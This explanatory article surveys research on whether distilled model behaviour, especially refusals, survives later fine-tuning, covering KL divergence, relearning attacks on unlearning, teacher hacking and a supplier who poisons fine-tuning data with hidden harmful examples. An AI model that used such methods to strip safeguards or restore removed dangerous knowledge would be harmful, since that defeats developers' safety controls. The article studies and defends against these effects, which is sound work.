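# How well distilled or imitated model behaviour survives later fine-tuning

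## What distillation and later fine-tuning are

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it mostly to save money, since a small student that answers nearly as well as a large teacher costs far less to run. They also use it to merge several specialised models into one, or to make a model do by default what it would otherwise do only when instructed.

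Most student models are trained further after distillation. For example, a hospital may fine-tune one on its own records, or a developer may correct its faults. If the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) are free to download, anyone can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. How much of the copied behaviour survives later training matters because people want refusals to last but want hidden faults from the teacher to disappear.

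### Copying text and copying probabilities

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" 0.95 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. To write, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model each token $i$ first receives a raw score, or logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

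$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, while working on image and speech recognisers. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network (the student) made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a large network (the teacher), which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised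 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, and a student could pick up a teacher's faults in the same way.

Language models can be distilled from text or from probabilities. In the text version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. This requires only the teacher's outputs, so it works even when the teacher is available only through a paid interface. In the probability version, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, which requires access to those probabilities and, in the simplest case, a shared vocabulary. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, both versions train the student toward the same distribution, because text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of it. The text version uses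 only one sampled token at each position instead of the full distribution.

### KL divergence in two directions

To train on probabilities, one needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. With $P$ for the teacher's distribution and $Q$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward: } D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

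Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With natural logarithms the terms are:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | +0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | +0.1386 |
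| Total | | | 0.085 | 0.092 |

The forward total comes from token A, to which the student gives too little probability. The reverse total comes from B and C, to which it gives too much. The totals are close here because the distributions are close, and more lopsided errors make them differ more. If the student's probabilities were (0.75, 0.249, 0.001), it would almost never produce a token that the teacher produces a tenth of the time, and the forward KL would be about 0.37 and the reverse only 0.10. If the two models were swapped, the student would give a tenth of its probability to a token the teacher almost never produces, and the forward KL would be about 0.10 and the reverse 0.37.

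Forward KL most heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student can form only one. Under forward KL the student's distribution spreads over both peaks, and under reverse KL it concentrates on one of them. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that a student fully trained with forward KL is on average more uncertain than its teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence between them. Reverse KL usually makes the student less uncertain, though not when the task is far too hard for it. The paper also shows that the two directions give almost the same training updates when the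 student can represent the teacher's distribution and already starts near it.

### Who writes the text

A divergence compares two distributions at one point in a text, and in off-policy distillation the teacher writes that text. Commonly, a strong model writes several hundred thousand solutions to mathematics problems, and a small model is fine-tuned on them. The weakness is that the student only practises continuing text the teacher wrote. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from text that training never covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite an older result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the sequence length.

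In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines compare off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of one's own moves. The on-policy method is often used to improve a small reasoning model that has already been trained off-policy. The Thinking Machines post reproduces results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. In those results, on-policy distillation raised a student's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that safe behaviour lasts better when it is copied on-policy. However, the method relies on the teacher scoring half-finished answers sensibly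 even when it would never have begun them, and Song and Zheng collect cases where the teacher fails to do this.

Practitioners tend to pair off-policy text with forward KL and on-policy text with reverse KL, but the two choices are independent. When Zucchet and Linderman varied them separately, changing the divergence affected the student's uncertainty two to three times as much as changing the source of the text. An experiment that changes both at once therefore cannot show which one made the difference.

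Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. Instead, the teacher gets extra information in its input. For example, a programming model might get the error message from its own failed attempt, and its better-informed predictions then train a copy that gets only the exercise.

Prompt distillation, or context distillation, applies the idea to a fixed prompt $c$. The student, without the prompt, learns to match the teacher with it:

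$$\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation because a permanent prompt takes up space in the model's limited input and requires extra computation on every request. Its everyday use is still to build a long system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before each conversation, into the model's weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with a prompt for medical questions in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it before distillation. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after off-policy distillation and 76.3% after on-policy distillation.

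### The kinds of later training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind. The trainer supplies prompts with answers, and training makes each token of the answer more probable given the tokens before it. The loss is computed only on those answers. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, point out that the model's behaviour after any other text can change only indirectly, through the weights that all behaviour shares. Such side effects can be large. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on company documents, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%, although the documents contained no direction to ignore instructions. With 30% chat data mixed into the training, the score was 79%. A round of on-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then raised it to 83%, and the model kept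 its new knowledge.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, or it can train a small add-on. The most popular add-on is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction from two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, with a constant scale $\gamma$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

An adapter of rank $r$ for a matrix with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns has about $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ trainable values, compared with $d_{in}d_{out}$ in the full matrix, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable values instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that training adapters works as well as training all the weights on small and medium datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold.

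LoRA and full fine-tuning can have different side effects even when the model learns equally well from both. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested a defence against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, and its protection varied when the attacker used adapters. A behaviour that survives LoRA may therefore not survive full-weight training, or the reverse. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of fine-tuning attacks, includes both methods.

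Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. DPO compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy from before the training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

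Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Developers often use DPO to teach refusals, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one.

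In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A score gives little information about which token earned it. Thinking Machines estimated that each answer provides roughly one bit of information, so a run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provides about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million values to store them in, and such adapters matched full-weight training in Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning tests.

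### Three questions that "survival" runs together

To check whether a student currently matches its teacher, researchers measure the KL divergence between the two models on fresh prompts, or give both models the same test. Safety tests usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, put 100 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. One teacher complied with 4 and its student with 6. This is weak evidence of a difference because the sample is so small; the 95% confidence interval for the student's ASR runs from 2.8% to 12.5%.

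A measured attack success rate (ASR) depends as much on the judge as on the sample. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews work arguing that ASR figures from different studies are not comparable when the studies define success differently. The rate also changes with the attacker's budget and the wording of the prompts. An average over ordinary prompts cannot reveal a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input.

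**Does the match survive further training?** This takes two measurements with a round of fine-tuning in between. Shang and colleagues define the rise in ASR as

$$\Delta \text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}$$

and fine-tune on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. A model that goes from 4% to 16% has a rise of 12 points. The starting level needs reporting too, since a model that already complies with nine requests in ten has little room to get worse. The result also belongs to the particular training that produced it, and harmless data and deliberately harmful data are very different trials.

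**Is an unwanted ability absent, or only unexpressed?** A model can fail every test of an ability and still have most of what it needs to perform it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports an example in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. These models relearned the first language faster than models that had never heard it, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers.

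The same effect is used to test safety. In a relearning attack, the tester fine-tunes the model on data that show the unwanted ability (the undesired set) and measures how fast the ability returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that the number of training steps means nothing alone, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the ability would need. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provided that comparison by training an "oracle" from scratch on data with the unwanted material filtered out. They attacked every model for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the worst result. Student models with almost identical outputs relearned at very different speeds depending on their starting weights.

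An oracle is practical for a model of 100 million parameters, the size in their language experiments, but rarely for a large one. Deeb and Roger offer a test that doesn't need one. They take a set of unrelated facts that a model is supposed to have lost, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and ask it about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help the model date another, so any of the remaining facts it recovers must have been in the weights all along. With the removal methods of 2024, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

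Fast relearning is good evidence that a model still had an ability, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that the ability was gone, because some defences slow down all fine-tuning. Relearning can also happen without the undesired data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless sentences with the same grammatical form as the removed material could bring it back within a few updates, in a case where text on the same topic did not. A user who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose may therefore restore the removed material by accident.

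## How faithfully a student copies its teacher

Later training can only keep or remove what the student learned from its teacher, which is sometimes less than it appears. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and mathematics, the students scored no higher than before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower.

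The crowd workers were responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time afterwards. ChatGPT, asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter student's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers then trained the same base model on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had written to resemble that test, and it scored 27. They concluded that a little fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, so a better base model helps more than extra imitation data.

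Distillation from reasoning models has since changed this. These models write long worked solutions before they answer, so a student can practise the steps as well as the conclusions. The small Qwen3 model described earlier gained more in mathematics from distillation than from reinforcement learning, with a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek has released Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the output of its much larger R1 model, and researchers now use these students as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the solutions of one such student to test defences against imitation. Companies want these defences because the outputs that customers find useful also make a model easier to copy.

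The 2026 paper *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that training on long solutions can also improve a model in other subjects, depending on the data and the base model. Performance in those subjects first falls and then recovers with longer training, so a short run can make the benefit look smaller than it is. This may have affected the results of Gudibande and colleagues, who made only one pass over their data, although chat conversations may not behave like worked solutions. The newer students also start from much stronger base models than LLaMA, which fits the 2024 view of where the ability comes from.

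### Losing safety the student already had

The student models in Gudibande et al. became less toxic as they imitated ChatGPT, because the LLaMA models they started from had no safety training. Many student models now have already been trained to refuse harmful requests before distillation, which can weaken those refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this on three teacher-student pairs: Llama (8 billion parameters into 3 billion), Gemma (9 into 2) and Qwen (7 into 3). The training data was a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the forward KL divergence to the teacher. They trained one version of each student on the data in chat format,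 with the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and another on the same text without the markers. The main tests all used the chat format, as a deployed product would.

The table gives the ASR, in percent, on two of the four benchmarks. The last column is for a student fine-tuned on the reference answers in chat format, without a teacher.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
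|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, distillation in chat format raised ASR by 1.5 to 8.3 points. As the last column shows, training on the same data without a teacher did as much damage as distillation for Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so imitation was probably not the cause in those cases. The teacher does seem to have increased the damage on HarmBench for Llama and Gemma.

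Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training links refusal to the chat markers, and that training on harmless chat data then weakens the link. To test this, they measured the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Distillation in chat format changed this direction substantially (cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means no change), while distillation in plain text barely changed it (0.97 to 0.99). But Llama's ASR on HarmBench also more than doubled after plain-text distillation, so changes in the refusal direction cannot fully explain the effect.

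The paper also names the student's format as the main driver, but its results don't fit that claim well, because the large losses came when the student's and teacher's formats matched. Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench was 13.4% when only the student used the chat format, 11.4% when only the teacher did, and 39.8% when both did.

Plain text is only a partial remedy. When the researchers removed the chat markers from the SORRY-Bench test, the Gemma student that had learned from plain text had an ASR of 41.0%, compared with 19.9% before distillation. The standard test includes those markers, so it did not detect some of the damage. Plain-text students also gained much less of the usefulness that people distil models to get.

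Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to strengthen refusals but saw them weaken. They fine-tuned three students on OpenAI's o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages not covered in training. The teacher's attack success rate on this test was 3.1%. Gemma's (2 billion parameters) rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after fine-tuning, and Qwen3's (8 billion) from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3's (8 billion) rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this rise was within chance. All three students also scored 4.6 to 7.8 points lower on school mathematics than before.

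Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The first, which they tested, is that many of o1-mini's answers were not plain refusals. A model judge classed about a third as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving anything harmful. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, ASR fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their original rates. Gemma's fell to 12.0%, still more than twice its original rate. The filtered dataset was also smaller, which could explain part of Gemma's improvement but not why the other two became safer than they were originally. The second cause, which the study did not test directly, is that students amplify the teacher's rare failures. The third is that narrow training makes a model forget other things. The loss in mathematics, which remained after the filtering, supports this.

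### Why another model's text can lower ability

In 2026 researchers tested for this loss of ability more directly. They used LoRA to train several students on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. The loss was larger on harder problems.

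Qwen students got worse even when they learned from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating a weaker teacher does not fully explain the loss. A line fitted through all the pairs of models also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally capable.

Teacher strength can still matter. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained students on other models' written reasoning about safety rules. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost 48% to 57% of its general performance when its teacher had only 1.5 billion. But *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that small, undertrained teachers can improve larger students during pretraining if the loss combines imitation with ordinary text prediction in the right proportion.

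The researchers also concluded that fitting surprising text does not explain the damage to the student. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. Across the pairs, perplexity was only weakly related to the loss of ability. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm.

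Their own explanation is that the student takes on the teacher's style of reasoning and is bad at using it. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics in a particular way, for example, and they stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers. If the explanation is right, the ability should still be there, and several results suggest that it is:

- A little training on the student's own earlier answers, on subjects unrelated to the tests, usually restored its performance.
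- Starting a solution with text from the student's earlier self also helped.
- In one experiment the student learned the other model's answers only under a label, "mode B". It then did badly in mode B and normally in mode A, which would be strange if training had damaged the weights in general.

Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) fits less well. It recovered only partly after full-weight training, and the labels did not separate its good and bad performance. A follow-up post, *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT*, describes training changes that preserve more of the ability.

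Distillation often trains a student on text that is both off-policy and written by another model, and these results help to separate the two effects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, another 2026 paper, found that off-policy fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs and internal representations far more than on-policy reinforcement learning does. But off-policy text did little harm when the students had written it themselves. The researchers had students write training answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then trained them on those answers without the instruction. The students lost almost nothing except on the instruction-following test, which penalises pirate talk. Prompt distillation with the student as its own teacher may therefore avoid most of this loss.

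### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student can also do badly because it copies its teacher too closely. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a small teacher trained on Shakespeare's text also learned to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students picked up the error, and did so more strongly when training gave more weight to the teacher.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied the general problem. A teacher is only an approximation of what its developers wanted, so a student can get closer to the teacher while getting further from the real goal. With $p_s^{(k)}$ for the student after $k$ steps of training, $p_t$ for the teacher and $\rho$ for the ideal distribution, teacher hacking occurs when

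$$\text{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, p_t)\ \text{falls while}\ \text{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, \rho)\ \text{rises.}$$

Teacher hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model improves only on its training data, because the student also matches its teacher better on new prompts.

Normally nobody can measure the distance to $\rho$, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, with 3 billion parameters, as the ideal. They trained a teacher (800 million parameters) and a student (250 million) on a small sample of the third model's summaries of news articles. They then distilled the teacher into the student for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's summaries. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance to the ideal model shrank at first and then grew.

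The effect did not appear when the teacher or the student generated new text for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Variety in the data also helped. Using fewer articles with several summaries each, while keeping the total number of summaries constant, made the hacking worse. Using two or three summaries for every article, which enlarged the dataset, reduced it. The models were small and of an older design, and the "ideal" was itself a model, so the experiment shows that teacher hacking can happen but not how common it is in current practice.

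Fresh text does not help if the teacher scores it inaccurately. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write 16 answers to each question and checked whether the distillation loss favoured right answers over wrong ones. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, it favoured a wrong answer on 23% to 27% of mathematics questions. With Qwen teachers on a hard test of specialist knowledge, the figure was 60% to 66%, and the largest teacher did worst.

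The paper calls this one of five "distillation traps". The other four concern the loss itself:

- Common words such as "the" contribute a great deal to the KL divergence at positions where neither model is likely to use them, which drowns out more useful differences.
- In mathematics, teacher and student agree on most tokens, so the useful information sits at the few points where the reasoning could branch.
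- Some methods score only the token that the student actually wrote, and lose what the teacher's probabilities reveal about the alternatives.
- Estimates of reverse KL from the teacher's text can be wildly unstable. Some of Zhan's came out close to zero and others near 100 billion.

Zhan and colleagues then tried to control how well a teacher teaches. They fine-tuned the original teacher $\pi_T$ into a new one, $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

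$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) + \eta\, D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_C)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards correct answers and $\pi_C$ is a small model that stands in for future students. The middle term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the new teacher close to the original. A negative $\eta$ pulls it toward the small model, and a positive $\eta$ pushes it away.

A Gemma student with 4 billion parameters solved 41.3% of one set of mathematics problems before distillation. It solved 52.3% after learning from the teacher with negative $\eta$, but only 16.5% after learning from the one with positive $\eta$, even though that second teacher scored 64.9%, compared with 63.9% for the original. In one typical failure, the second teacher's students reached the right answer, began to check it and switched to a wrong one. Given the same half-finished solution, the teacher kept the right answer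 89% to 95% of the time.

The average divergence between student and teacher was a poor predictor of this. On those problems it was 0.117 per token for the original Gemma teacher, 0.129 for the teacher that taught well and 0.136 for the teacher that taught badly. The share of questions on which the loss favoured a wrong answer was much more informative, at 22.8%, 18.4% and 38.5% respectively.

### Agreement on the training prompts and elsewhere

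A student can match the teacher's probabilities exactly on every training prompt and still differ from the teacher on other prompts. Its distillation loss is then as low as it can go, so more training on the same data would not change the student. As Tiapkin and colleagues note, a loss of zero guarantees a perfect copy only if the training text covers everything the teacher might write for practically every prompt, and no finite dataset covers that much.

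Whether a student copies its teacher correctly outside the training data has to be tested. Hinton's digit recogniser identified 3s although its training set had none. But the students Pathmanathan and Huang studied still gave some unsafe answers after learning to reason about safety. Their token probabilities were closer to their pre-distillation values on these answers than on the safe ones, which suggests that a student falls back on its old behaviour where the copying is incomplete. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore drew eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but also reduced general ability somewhat. Neither the teacher's size nor its own safety predicted how safe its students would be.

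As with a backdoor, an average over ordinary prompts can hide such a difference. If the teacher begins refusing a dangerous request with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.01, the forward KL for that choice is about 4.5, which is very large. If such requests make up one prompt in a thousand and the models agree on all the others, the average is 0.0045, about a twentieth of the divergence in the three-token example above. This student is a faithful copy for someone who needs it to answer customers' questions, but not for someone who needs it to refuse dangerous requests.

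*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much more the teacher and student differ when continuing text the student began than when continuing text the teacher began. This can reveal a mismatch even on familiar prompts. When only the outputs are available, *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) has a judge read one answer from each model and guess which is the teacher's. The judge sees the answers in both orders, to check that its guess is consistent. Both tests depend on choosing the right prompts.

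A student can do better at a task while agreeing less with its teacher. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the training run with the highest task success rate (0.539) had the lowest agreement with the teacher (0.573, compared with 0.625 to 0.781 for the others). That run used about three times as much of the teacher's output as the others, so the comparison is not a fair test of the method.

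## Objectives that separate desired from undesired data

Ordinary distillation applies the same loss to every prompt, even where the teacher's behaviour is unwanted. A developer who has examples of both wanted and unwanted behaviour can train on each differently. Most methods for this come from machine unlearning, whose goal is to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

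The usual objective has two terms. With $R$ for the desired set and $F$ for the undesired set (from "retain" and "forget"), training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\, D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \lambda\, L_F(\theta)$$

The first term is a distillation loss on the desired set. Its teacher $\pi_T$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the loss trains the student to keep its old behaviour on that data. Some methods use an ordinary text-prediction loss instead. The second term applies to the undesired set, with weight $\lambda$.

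The two are hard to balance. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Training it only to make the text of the books less probable reduced its score on Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 0. But its score on general questions also fell from 84.3 to 0, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 61.5% to 24.9%, about what guessing would give. With a KL term on a desired set, the model kept most of its general ability (78.7 on general questions and 60.2% on MMLU), but also its knowledge of Harry Potter (38.3).

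### Choices for the second term

Lee and colleagues compared three common choices. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) reverses ordinary training on the undesired set, making the text less probable by minimising

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\, \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) makes the model as uncertain as possible. It pulls the next-token probabilities toward the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

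$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\, D\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, the loss is

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\, \| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \|^2$$

In RMU, $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). On the desired set, RMU penalises any change from the original activations.

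An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, chose the direction more deliberately. The method subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it, then pushed the activations on undesired text in the resulting direction. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

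The second term can also be a distillation loss with a different teacher. In 2023 Chundawat and colleagues proposed an "incompetent teacher" for image classifiers and similar networks. In their scheme, which *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) also uses, the student learns from a competent teacher and an incompetent one. The incompetent teacher is a network with random, untrained weights, and the student copies it on the undesired set:

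$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\, D\big(\pi_{\text{random}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

To compare these choices, suppose that after a harmful prompt a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7, "Sorry" 0.2 and "Well" 0.1, and that the answer in the undesired set begins with "Sure". The table shows how each output-based loss would change these probabilities. The figures for the two teachers are invented but typical.

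| Second term | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradDiff | toward 0 | not fixed | not fixed |
| MaxEnt | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Untrained teacher | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Safe teacher | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

GradDiff's loss has no lower bound. It starts at $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ and reaches $-4.6$ when "Sure" has a probability of 0.01. The size of the gradient on the token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so the gradient grows from 0.3 toward 1 as training lowers that probability. This helps to explain the collapse in the Harry Potter experiment. GradDiff also doesn't specify which tokens gain the lost probability, so in a real vocabulary "Certainly" could replace "Sure".

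The MaxEnt push on "Sure" starts at 0.37 and falls to zero at the target, where all tokens are equally likely. But with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, equal probabilities produce gibberish, and an untrained teacher's output is hardly better. Of the four, only the safe teacher makes the model refuse in plain words. RMU isn't in the table because it sets no target for the outputs. It scrambles the activations, and the later layers compute the outputs from those.

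### Two teachers: ROPD

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used a safe teacher to repair a model that someone had sabotaged. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a chat model on data from an outside supplier so that it can turn questions into database queries. The supplier has hidden 1,500 harmful examples in the data. The resulting model writes good queries but complies with about 60% of harmful requests. Their method, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), works as follows:

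1. Freeze two teachers. The safety teacher is the original model from before the fine-tuning, and the task teacher is the sabotaged model.
2. Start the student as a copy of the sabotaged model.
3. Send each harmful prompt to the safety teacher and each database task to the task teacher, according to the dataset it came from.
4. At every token, move the student's probabilities toward those of the chosen teacher.

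The loss at each token is a forward KL divergence over the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens (50 in the ablation below), with all other tokens lumped together:

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar q \log\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $p$ the student's, and $\bar q$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities each assigns to everything outside the top $K$. The published algorithm compares the models on stored examples and never has the student generate text, so it isn't on-policy in the usual sense, despite the method's name.

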